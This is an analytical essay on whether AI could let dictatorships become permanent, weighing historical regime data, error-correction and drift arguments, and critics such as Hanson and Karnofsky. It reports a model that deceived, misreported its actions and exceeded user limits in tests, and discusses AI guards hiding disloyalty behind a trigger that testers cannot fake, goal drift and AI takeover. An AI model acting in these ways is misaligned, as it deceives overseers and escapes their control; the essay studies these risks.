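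In a blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers who take big risks. Later leaders have risen through an established bureaucracy, and some believe in the cause only half-heartedly. Caplan thinks the prospects stay bleak until the whole revolutionary generation is dead and depend on luck even then, and he considers China amazingly lucky to have got a pragmatist like Deng instead of another fanatic. He wrote on Econlib in 2010 that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation wasn't evil enough to keep it. He thought that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

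North Korea fits this theory poorly, because power has passed from father to son twice there without the regime softening much. Caplan's readers debated whether a dynasty solves the problem of succession. A ruler who trusts his son can train him to be brutal, but the children of exceptionally ruthless rulers will probably be less ruthless than their parents.

China's later history also suggests that softening can reverse. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes a 1987 proposal that would have given the reformer Zhao Ziyang more authority to loosen the system. The Communist Party's central committee didn't approve it, and the Tiananmen crackdown came about eighteen months later. Pei thinks the chance of success was below 50% even then. He believes the party has since moved back towards totalitarianism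 without any change of regime. So a succession makes a regime's values less predictable but doesn't reliably improve them.

If Caplan is right about succession, a ruler who didn't age would be very dangerous. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Caplan put the chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80% if he had been able to stop ageing. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University, the podcast's next guest, disagreed. *AGI and Lock-in* reports a then-unpublished analysis by Sandberg, which found that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

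Sandberg used records of political leaders to estimate how the risk of losing power changes with age, and then modelled a world in which rulers don't grow old. The risk is high at first, falls as a ruler gets rid of his rivals, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. The dictators in his data ruled for about 12 years on average, and without ageing this rises to 16. If the risk is treated as constant for simplicity, ageing accounts for only a quarter of it. Most dictators are removed by the people around them long before old age would end their rule.

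Sandberg's average is compatible with a few very long reigns. If one dictator in 50 ruled for an extra 200 years and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years. Stalin might have been one of the few, since he had already survived the dangerous early period and killed most of his potential rivals. But Caplan's 80% is a strong claim. Stalin had been dead for about 65 years when the two interviews took place, so to have an 80% chance of still being in power, he would have needed a yearly risk of losing it of only about 0.3%. Even for the average monarch, the yearly risk is about 5%, or around 15 times as high, leaving aside natural deaths and foreign invasions.

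Sandberg's model covers how long rulers stay in office, while Caplan's account of the Soviet Union and China is about what happens to a regime's aims when a ruler leaves. A regime might survive its ruler's death and still lose the ideology he wanted to preserve, so ageing could matter more for value lock-in than the four-year figure suggests.

Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medical advances might explain this, or dictators might have become better at holding on to power. If they have, the record since 1946 understates how long today's dictators will last.

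### What digital control has done so far

The best-known evidence on AI comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined data on Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest since the early 2010s. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. People protest more readily in good weather, but good weather increased unrest less where the authorities had bought more of the technology. This comparison helps separate the technology's effect from other differences between places. Companies that won the contracts later produced more new software for both the state and commercial customers, so a government that buys surveillance may also improve the technology it will use later.

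This is good evidence that facial recognition can suppress protest in a state that already has a large police force, but not that it kept the regime in power, because China's government wasn't close to collapse even in places that didn't buy the technology. Protest is also only one threat to a regime. Cameras in public squares offer less protection against a general or a party rival who helps run the surveillance system.

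Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright reported in *The Digital Dictators* (2020) that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017. On average, the survivors had used significantly more digital repression, such as online censorship and surveillance, than those that fell. The same article found that the typical dictatorship's time in power rose from about ten years between 1946 and 2000 to nearly 25 years since then.

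Digital tools may explain part of this increase, but there are other explanations. Rich, well-organised governments can afford more surveillance, and they would probably last longer than others even without it. Military regimes, which are the most fragile, also became much less common after the 1980s, and this alone would raise the typical length of rule. All these results predate the most capable AI systems and concern tools that help human police and censors, who can still refuse to cooperate.

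### Using the record to judge an AI-backed regime

The historical record is a reasonable starting point for case A. At the typical failure rate, about one autocracy in twelve would last 50 years, and a well-organised party state or a monarchy would have a better chance. If AI already helps such governments, the figure should be higher. The national autocrat in case A would still have foreign rivals, and he would still depend on soldiers and officials unless AI had replaced them.

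None of the regimes in these datasets ruled the whole world, so they provide much weaker evidence about case D. Each had neighbours who could invade, shelter exiles or show its subjects a better way to live, and revolutions could spread from one country to the next. A world regime would have no neighbours, but a successful coup in its capital could change the government of everyone on Earth at once. All past regimes also depended on people who aged and could change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that past instability is not strong evidence that a stable regime would be impossible, because AI might remove many of the usual causes of collapse.

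The historical record can't rule out permanence, even for ordinary regimes. If one in every hundred new autocracies were permanent, about three of the 280 regimes since 1946 would be, and in 2010 they would have looked much like any other long-lived dictatorship.

Making a regime permanent takes much more than making it last longer. If AI removed four-fifths of the typical 5% yearly risk, the regime would last 100 years on average. To bring the risk down to five in a million a year, AI would have to remove 99.99% of it. Finnveden and his co-authors say their list of past causes isn't meant to be complete, and Treisman's work suggests that many autocracies fell because of blunders that no list would have predicted. Even if AI dealt with invasion, ageing, coups and revolt, a remaining one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of serious error would still end the regime after a thousand years on average.

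## How AI could make a regime last, and what could still end it

A near-permanent regime's yearly risk of ending can be at most about five in a million from all causes combined, so its weakest protection largely determines how long it lasts.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions in which AI systems do every job that survival requires, from commanding the army to producing energy. MacAskill's Forethought essay on path-dependence gives a concrete version, in which a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. The power builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution and stores copies of the AGI in several places. If later systems seem to be straying, the regime loads the original AGI and asks it to check them. MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

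### Storing values without errors

Writing preserves values poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. With AGI, a ruler could store a whole mind, such as a digital emulation of a human brain or a new AI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Officials could then consult it about matters the founders never considered.

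A stored mind is data, which hardware occasionally corrupts. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of every bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. An error then survives only if more than half the copies flip on the same day. If each copy has a probability p of flipping on a given day, and k is the smallest majority of N copies, the daily chance of a lasting error is roughly the number of ways to choose k copies from N, multiplied by pᵏ.

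Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a billion and the mind takes up a petabyte, or 8 million billion bits. After a million years, the results would be:

| Copies of each bit | Damage after a million years |
|---|---|
| 1 | About a quarter of all bits are wrong |
| 3 | About 9 million bits are wrong |
| 5 | A 3% chance that even one bit is wrong |
| 7 | A 1 in 10 billion chance that even one bit is wrong |

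Even after a trillion years, seven copies would leave only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of any bit being wrong. Engineers also have error-correcting codes that need much less extra storage. A similar method protects the mind while it is running. Several machines perform each step of a calculation and pass on the most common answer. The duplication needed grows slowly with the length of the calculation, so a trillion steps need only about twice as much as a million.

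These figures assume that errors occur independently, but a meteor strike could destroy every copy in a building at once. Keeping copies in different places guards against this. Suppose there are four sites, disasters destroy each one about every 27 years, and the regime rebuilds it from the others within a day. The chance of losing all four on the same day at any point in a million years is then about 1 in 27 million.

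Voting among copies and storing them far apart don't protect against a flaw that every copy shares. If the founders described their values badly, error correction will preserve the mistake. Someone with access to every site could also delete all the copies. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could wipe out well-stored values.

Worldwide natural catastrophes are rare. Ord puts the natural risk to humanity's survival at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. That alone would be a fifth of the yearly risk that a regime could face and still last. But an AI-run state should be tougher than humanity is today. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared, and biological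 pandemics wouldn't affect them.

### Replacing soldiers and officials with AI

The people around a ruler have been the greatest danger to him, so an army of loyal AI systems would remove the most common cause of collapse. Finnveden and his co-authors give several reasons why AI could be more loyal than people. Nearly all humans want things besides their employer's success, such as status or survival, whereas designers might build an AI whose only goals are the regime's. They could run it through thousands of simulated crises to see what it does. They might also learn to read its thoughts directly.

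The problem of getting AI systems to have the intended goals is still unsolved, but the three authors argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. AI at roughly human level would be enough. A dominant regime could ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive methods to make its own AI safe. The AI's values would also only have to be close to the ruler's, since a ruler might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to AI over a long series of human heirs.

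*AGI and Lock-in* first appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Developers have since built far more capable systems, and recent results would worry a would-be autocrat. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

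Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In Astra's case, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult jobs instead of giving up early, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. An autocrat would face the same trade-off with AI guards. If they stop to ask permission at every obstacle, they may be too slow to defeat a coup. If they push through every obstacle, they may do things he never wanted, and he may not find out in time if they also misreport what they did.

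This is good evidence that a leading developer couldn't reliably produce obedient AI agents in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about what will be possible after decades of work. OpenAI was judging the model as a public product, and it planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the model. Doing too much to complete an assigned task is also different from plotting against the person who assigned it.

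It is harder to find out whether current systems could plot. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether the models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI would notice, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A ruler would want firm answers to both questions before replacing his human guards with AI.

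A ruler might find smarter AI systems harder to control. An OpenAI essay, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, warns that an AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its goals were perfectly aligned. A ruler could avoid this by using only human-level AI, but would then have to stop everyone else from building anything better.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely heavily on fear, but they can't imprison an AI agent or threaten its family, and the agent may be able to copy itself abroad. They also rely on loyalty to the party or the nation, which an AI can only simulate. Foreign AI agents can attack from a distance. If a government's popularity depends on economic growth, AI may deliver that growth but also put millions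 of people out of work and turn them against the government.

The points about fear and loyalty are weaker than they look. Governments punish people because what people want can conflict with what they are ordered to do. If designers can choose what an AI wants, the regime doesn't need to frighten it, and the AI doesn't need to feel loyal as long as it always acts loyally. Veitch assumes that nobody will be able to align AI as it develops, which is the point in dispute. His argument about borders is stronger, at least for a national autocracy with foreign enemies. A world regime would have no foreign enemies, and unemployed citizens could do little against an army that didn't need them.

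Even if AI guards turned on a ruler, their revolt might not free anyone. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, the likely result is a world run by AI systems with goals that nobody intended. The revolt would end the ruler's lock-in but might start another. A high risk of AI disloyalty therefore makes permanent human dictatorship less likely without making the future much safer.

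### Preventing the AI's goals from changing

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but an AI's goals could change even if it runs correctly. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Designers could leave most of these influences out of an AI, but an AI that governs a changing world has to keep learning. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning may change them. The concepts in a goal can also shift. For example, an AI told to protect all citizens may have to decide whether a digital copy of a citizen counts as one.

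*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several safeguards. A regime could frequently reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state, so that they had little time to drift. For jobs that require long experience, such as research, copies that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise the AI researcher and approve each new design. For an important decision, the regime could load several copies of the original AI and give each of them the evidence in a different order. If the order affected their answers, the regime would have reason to suspect a problem.

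The copies could then vote, but voting only works well against random drift. Suppose nine copies vote, each with an independent 10% chance of having drifted. The chance that most of them have drifted is about 0.09%. But if there is also a 1% chance that some argument would mislead all nine, the majority will be wrong at least 1% of the time, and adding more copies won't bring that below 1%.

The regime could also test its AI systems by simulating situations in which they might betray it. But a disloyal system could wait for a signal that testers can't fake. For example, multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but no known method can recover the primes from the result in a reasonable time. A system could behave loyally until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular number. Testers who didn't know the factors couldn't include them in a test. Finnveden and his co-authors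 suggest supervising any system that receives such an unusual input, and inspecting its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote the necessary resources could eventually develop highly transparent AI.

Moral reflection is a deeper problem. After thinking for centuries about how to serve the nation, an AI might conclude that its founders misunderstood what was good for it. If copies of the original AI reject this conclusion when they hear a summary of it, the regime can treat it as drift. If the arguments convince them too, the regime has no obvious way to tell whether the AI has abandoned its goal or understood it better. The three authors allow that institutions which took philosophy seriously might all end up behaving in similar ways, whatever values they began with, for example if there are objective moral truths.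 If that happened, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could keep their original values.

A regime could build simple AI systems to recognise arguments that might undermine its values and keep those arguments from its decision-makers. When it couldn't settle a dilemma without them, it could choose a safe but second-best option. It could also forbid philosophy altogether. In the most extreme case, it could stop all technological and social change so that its AI never faced a new situation. Even incoherent values might last indefinitely if nobody was allowed to examine them.

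A regime that halted progress before it could travel to other stars would last only as long as life on Earth. The sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals in one to two billion years. A ruler who mainly wanted people on Earth to worship him might accept that limit, but one who wanted to own galaxies would not. Halting progress could also be most of the harm the regime did, because a free civilisation might have spread through space.

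If AI systems have feelings or interests, constantly resetting and interrogating billions of them as a safeguard could be a moral catastrophe, even if the regime treated its human subjects well.

### Rulers who don't die and heirs made to order

Ending ageing would matter more for an AI-backed ruler than for past dictators. Sandberg puts the average dictator's reign at 12 years with ageing and 16 without it. If the yearly risks are constant, these figures imply that a dictator whose only danger was ageing would rule for about 48 years. Loyal AI guards could quadruple the average reign, but they couldn't make it permanent unless the ruler also stopped ageing or found a reliable way to pass on his values.

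MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But *AGI and Lock-in* warns that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others, which seems a serious problem. An AI designed from scratch to serve the regime's goals would be safer, since it could be indifferent to which copy was in charge.

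A ruler who lives for thousands of years could also change his mind. The technology that could give believers unshakeable faith might also keep his aims from changing. MacAskill points out that people could change their preferences in ways that would make them unwilling to change back. For example, someone might choose to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want never to lose that desire. This is easiest to imagine for digital people, whose minds are stored as code, but advances in neuroscience might eventually make it possible for biological people too.

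The alternative is to design one's successors, whether AI systems or children. This could lock in a society's values even without a dictator. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and a generation with better ideas replaces them. If moral progress works the same way, it might stop once each generation can ensure that the next shares its values.

A ruler who designs his successors has to decide exactly what goals they should have, knowing that he won't be there to correct a mistake. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that perhaps almost nobody would build an extremely stable institution whose goals they couldn't later change. But a ruler who keeps the power to change the regime's goals is a source of instability for as long as he lives.

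### Suppressing rivals

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with military and economic dominance that nobody can contest could stop anyone else from overthrowing it. At the extreme, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year, so watching eight billion people would have cost around $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the cost after 20 years would be about $7 trillion a year. An economy with AGI might also be far richer than ours.

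Less surveillance would probably be enough. The regime would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving to start their own civilisation in space. It might not need to control what people said, because no human opinion could turn its AI systems against it. A permanent regime could therefore leave daily life much freer than Stalin did, although nothing would force it to. Hacking is the most uncertain threat to such a regime. An attack that a decentralised world could contain might spread everywhere if the whole world depended on one system.

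The argument assumes that the dominant institution acts as one, but a ruling group might split. Suppose ten people take power together. They no longer need the army's consent, but they still have to agree on what the AI should enforce, and each has a reason to gain secret control of it before the others do. They could have an AI built to enforce a compromise, provided they all trusted whoever built it. If it worked, later quarrels might not threaten the regime. The danger of a split is therefore probably greatest in the early years, before the group has handed enforcement to the AI.

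AI systems could also split if different parts of the institution interpreted its goals differently. A central interpreter would prevent this, but a fault in it would affect the whole institution. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts. Colonies around distant stars couldn't consult a centre quickly, so each would carry the same stored values and a procedure for resolving differences if the colonies met.

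Alien civilisations are different, because they might already be stronger than the regime when they meet it. The models that seem best suggest that we won't see any for billions of years, even if aliens are fairly common. The outcome of a meeting would depend on whether territory in space is easier to hold than to take. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled all the galaxies within its reach by then would never meet an outsider again.

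A regime could also end for physical reasons. Usable energy will eventually run out, and some unknown event might disrupt the whole universe. Standard cosmology doesn't predict such an event, but scientists have studied the universe for only a few hundred years, and it is less than 14 billion years old.

These limits don't matter in a million-year future, but they could determine how bad a lock-in is in a longer one. If aliens ended a regime after a billion years, it would have ruled for 0.1% of a trillion-year future. By the earlier loss formula, with d at 0.9 and no lasting damage, that future would lose 0.09% of its value, the same share that a million-year future would lose to a thousand-year regime. This estimate is optimistic, since the aliens might keep what they conquered.

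### After the last invention

New technologies have often upset old orders, but this cause of change would disappear at technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress, and perhaps much more, in less than ten years. A regime might therefore get through most of the dangerous inventions within a few decades. Those decades would be unusually risky for the regime, since its human leaders would have to respond to each invention far faster than any government has before.

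Finnveden and his co-authors think that a dominant regime could be secure even before maturity. If it already had vastly more loyal AI systems than everyone else combined, almost any invention would help it at least as much as it helped its opponents. They mention better AI as an exception. A regime might rely on older systems because it had proved them loyal, and a group that secretly built something much more capable could then threaten it.

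Two of the regime's protections therefore conflict. Stopping research is the surest way to keep its AI from drifting, but a regime that stops research never reaches maturity, so it would have to prevent people from discovering disruptive inventions for as long as it lasted. If it allowed research to continue, it would have to trust that its AI systems could learn everything there is to know without changing their goals. Neither course is obviously impossible.

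Advanced AI might also protect rulers from their mistakes, which seem to have ended many past autocracies. MacAskill expects AI to forecast events much better than any human adviser, so that leaders would rarely lose power by accident. A ruler could still ignore the AI's advice, unless he had already handed the decisions over to it.

### How confident the authors are

*AGI and Lock-in* is more confident about some steps of its argument than others, and its confidence also varies with the length of time considered. It treats as solid the claims that an institution could preserve detailed information about its values and that a dominant institution could prevent outside disruption. It is less certain that people could give AI the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. It identifies no credible objection to total stability, but acknowledges that it has no argument ruling out every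 possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Lasting trillions of years would be harder, since the civilisation would have to develop space travel and might meet aliens or an unforeseen physical event. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible. They see fairly robust grounds for calling it at least plausible, and suggest a probability of at least 20%.

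These judgments are about what is feasible, not how long a particular dictator's regime is likely to last. The claim also assumes that AGI exists and that most of the world's military and economic power supports the institution at the start. Someone could accept all of this and still think permanent dictatorship very unlikely.

The result also depends most on the uncertain steps. The calculated risk of a storage error is almost negligible, but nobody can calculate the risk of drift in a similar way. If the yearly chance of drift were 1 in 10,000, the regime would be limited to about 10,000 years. If it were 1 in a billion, drift would be irrelevant for a million years. No experiment so far could tell these rates apart, because nobody has watched an AI system pursue a goal for even a century.

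### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an AI-backed power would keep its values or rule everywhere. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) responds to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which warned that immortal AI systems could fix one set of values for as long as civilisation lasts. Hanson replies that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die of old age either, but its values change and it "consistently rots".

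The comparison with firms is weaker than it seems, because firms change partly when their founders leave and competitors force them to adapt, and an AI-run world regime might have neither problem. Software usually stops working because programmers alter it or the systems around it change. A regime that kept the original software and controlled the systems around it could avoid much of this. But Hanson is right that being able to copy an AI doesn't show that its goals will stay the same while it learns, and *AGI and Lock-in* also considers this step one of the less certain ones.

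His next objection is that immortality doesn't lead to world domination, since many immortal beings could compete with one another. He thinks MacAskill needs a scenario in which one AI very quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he has long been sceptical of such scenarios. In his view, the other scenarios MacAskill mentions don't explain how a single power would take over. This was a fair criticism of the book's argument as he describes it. MacAskill's later essay offers more routes to lock-in, including an alliance that gains a decisive lead over several years and a world divided permanently among several powers. Neither requires a sudden AI takeover, though a decisive lead still depends on very fast AI progress.

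Hanson also points out that a power from Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't last forever. This matters a great deal to the claim about trillions of years, but it doesn't address worries about the next million.

Competition might also decide which values survive. Hanson accuses MacAskill of confusing a takeover with competition that gradually makes the fittest values the most common without anyone ruling the world. He expects values to converge much faster if a central authority regulates this competition, and he worries that such an authority could impose permanent values.

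*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that values could survive even in a competitive world because AI systems might be equally competent whatever their ultimate goals. A human soldier's beliefs affect how well he fights, but a religious state and a libertarian one could use equally good AI generals and engineers, so neither would have to give up its values to keep pace.

But a state that guards against drift by running every important calculation several times, resetting its best researchers and banning dangerous ideas will probably fall behind a rival that takes more risks. A world regime could keep these safeguards because it would have no rivals. A regime that held only part of the world might have to give up some of them to survive, unless its territory was very easy to defend. Hanson's emphasis on competition is therefore much more persuasive for a permanent partial regime (case C) than for a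 permanent world regime (case D).

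## How likely temporary control is to become permanent

Even if AI could keep a regime in power for a million years, somebody would first have to take power, decide to keep it for good and succeed everywhere. The chance of a permanent world regime is therefore a product of four probabilities:

- Someone gains control of a country, or of the most advanced AI systems, with the help of AI.
- They want to keep that control indefinitely.
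- They extend it across the world.
- They never lose it.

Each probability is conditional on everything above it on the list. A ruler who achieves everything except worldwide reach ends up in case C, and one who achieves everything except keeping control ends up in case B.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives the most explicit calculation, covering roughly the next century. It multiplies three estimates: a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The result is about 0.3%. 80,000 Hours is unsure of all three numbers and invites readers to substitute their own.

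The first two numbers seem low compared with other views. When MacAskill wrote his Forethought essay in 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an extremely stable society would be possible once AGI exists. Together, these views imply at least a 45% chance that entrenchment becomes possible. If we also assume a 90% chance that somebody tries, the product rises to about 2%. It stays low because of the 5%. That figure covers both achieving worldwide reach and never losing power, so we can't tell how much 80,000 Hours doubts each one.

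Multiplying rough guesses like these can mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to become very powerful or only modestly powerful. If it is very powerful, entrenchment has a 45% chance of being possible and an attempt has a 9% chance of success. If it is modestly powerful, the figures are 5% and 1%. The averages are 25% and 5%, as in the original calculation, but the true overall chance is about 1.6 times what multiplying the averages would suggest, because entrenchment is most likely to be possible when an attempt is also most likely to succeed.

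### From one country to the whole world

A ruler already in power could attempt permanent rule without a coup, by using AI to strengthen their position. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so many rulers could try this.

More countries might become authoritarian. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts predicted how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected little change overall. But if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more authoritarian states and a 5% chance of five or more. The survey didn't cover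 how long they would stay authoritarian, and a country that becomes authoritarian by 2040 could be democratic again by 2050.

MacAskill thinks that people who gain power will probably want to keep it. Keeping power helps them promote whatever they value, and giving it up risks handing the future to someone they despise. If they expect to live indefinitely, they also have a selfish reason to keep power. During very fast technological change, they could also justify mass surveillance as protection against dangers such as homemade bioweapons. He cites many rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs, including Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Examples like this are good evidence that rulers want to entrench their values, but also that they can fail to do so.

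Elected governments may be different. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, notes that most of today's governments try to improve their citizens' lives and don't aim to preserve society as it is forever. He suspects this could change once technology leaves less room for improvement, because a government might then prefer to keep things as they are.

No one has yet managed to extend control across the whole world. According to 80,000 Hours, the British Empire at its peak held about 25% of the world's land and people, and the Mongols controlled about 20% of the land and 30% of the people.

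Caplan's 2008 estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes, depend heavily on whether the world becomes a single country. He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decrease during the next thousand years, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. These figures are consistent only if he put the chance of the world becoming a single country at 20% or less, since 25% of anything higher would exceed his overall 5%.

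### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill explains how a short period in power could become permanent. Suppose the leaders of a new world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. In that time, they make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. The extent of their control could grow too, for example if a group first secures its own position and only later fixes particular laws.

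How many regimes escape depends on the chance of failure at each renewal. If every renewal fails with probability 20%, the share of regimes that survive ten renewals is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The share keeps shrinking towards zero, so no regime survives for ever. Now suppose the chance of failure starts at 20% and halves each time:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

About 65% of regimes never end, and nearly all the failures happen in the first three renewals.

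Even if the risk of failure falls with each renewal, some regimes will last for ever only if the chances of failure at all renewals add up to a finite total. If the chance starts at 20% and halves each time, the total is 40%. If it is instead 20% divided by the number of the renewal (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on), the total grows without limit and every regime eventually falls.

A million years is a less demanding standard than for ever. If each term is twice as long as the last and runs its full length once secured, 16 successful renewals are enough. These illustrative figures show the difference:

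| Chance that a renewal fails | Survive ten renewals (about 20,000 years) | Survive a million years | Never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| 5% every time | 60% | 44% | 0% |
| 20% divided by the number of the renewal | 54% | 49% | 0% |
| 20%, then halving | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A regime that never gets better at renewing its power could still last a very long time if each term is twice as long as the one before. With a 20% chance of failure at each renewal, its expected duration over the first million years is about 40,000 years. If terms stayed at ten years instead of doubling, the expected duration would be 50 years.

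This makes the doubling of the terms a much bigger assumption than it seems. A regime has to halve its yearly risk of failure just to keep the same chance of failure over a term twice as long. If the chance of failure per term also halves, the yearly risk has to fall to about a quarter of its previous level at every renewal. In the version where 65% of regimes never end, the yearly risk is about 1% during the first renewed term and has to be below one in a million by the eighth, which begins about 2,500 years after the takeover.

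Any yearly risk that doesn't shrink would eventually end the sequence of renewed terms. Suppose the AI systems that guard the regime have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of drifting from their goals. This adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of failure in a 20-year term. But the tenth renewed term would last about 10,000 years, so the same risk would give it a 64% chance of ending early.

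The dispute is therefore over whether the risk of collapse falls fast enough. It could fall as a ruler removes rivals early on, replaces unreliable officials with AI, and gets past the most disruptive inventions, since each step would make some causes of past collapses less dangerous. But a flaw in the AI's goals doesn't become less likely just because the regime has lasted. The record of past rulers can also give a false impression of growing safety, because fragile rulers fall first and the average risk among those who remain declines even if no individual ruler becomes safer.

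*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a shorter route to permanent control. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator secures 10 years in power, uses them to secure 20 more, and gets AGI before those 20 are over. This is more plausible than an endless series of improvements by human effort, because he has to secure power without AGI only twice. But it works only if AGI can bring his yearly risk of losing power almost to zero and keep it there.

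### Whether a free world would lock something in eventually

A society that prevents one takeover may still face a later one. If it has a fixed chance p each year of entering a stable state it can never leave, the chance that it has done so within t years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. For any p above zero, this chance approaches 100% as t increases. When p is 0.1%, it is 63% after a thousand years and more than 99% after five thousand.

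Karnofsky makes an informal version of this argument. Societies that oppose lock-in would keep getting chances to change their minds, while a few years under a society that favours it might be enough to make lock-in permanent. He adds that digital people, human-like minds that run on computers, could live much faster than we do, so a great deal of history might fit into the rest of this century.

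The stable state in this argument need not be authoritarian. Suppose the 0.1% consists of a 0.02% chance of permanent dictatorship and a 0.08% chance of something else, such as extinction, a lasting division between several powers, or a liberal constitution that AI enforces. The world would almost certainly end up in one of these states, but the chance of a dictatorship would be only 20%. MacAskill thinks even the American founders might turn out to have locked in some of their values. The Constitution has preserved those values in recognisable form for more than two centuries, and they could persist much longer if the United States builds superintelligence first and AI-enforced institutions adopt them.

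The yearly chance might not stay fixed either. If a free society began with a 0.1% yearly chance of entering a stable state and halved it every century, the chance that it would ever enter one would be about 18%. But like the dictator, the free society would find it hard to keep reducing the danger for thousands of years.

The LessWrong post *Until the stars burn out* applies the same reasoning to the chance that a supposedly permanent lock-in ends. For one maintained by a superintelligent AI, it tentatively suggests a yearly chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion, as something like a 50% confidence interval. This implies an expected duration of between 100,000 and a trillion years. The post also points out that a very capable AI could end a lock-in deliberately if it found a better way to achieve its goals. Greater intelligence would help the AI prevent accidents but might make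 a deliberate end more likely.

If lock-ins can both begin and end, the share of time the world spends locked in depends on how often they begin and how long they last. Suppose a free world has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of falling under a world dictatorship. If dictatorships last a thousand years on average, the world will spend about a sixth of its time under one. If they last 100,000 years on average, that share rises to about 95%, even though the yearly chance of a takeover is the same.

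### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this century could be the most important in history, partly because AI might fix the shape of society for billions of years. He later called lock-in one of the two weakest points of the series. He said his discussion of it had been "pretty hand-wavy" and relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel rather than a thorough technical report.

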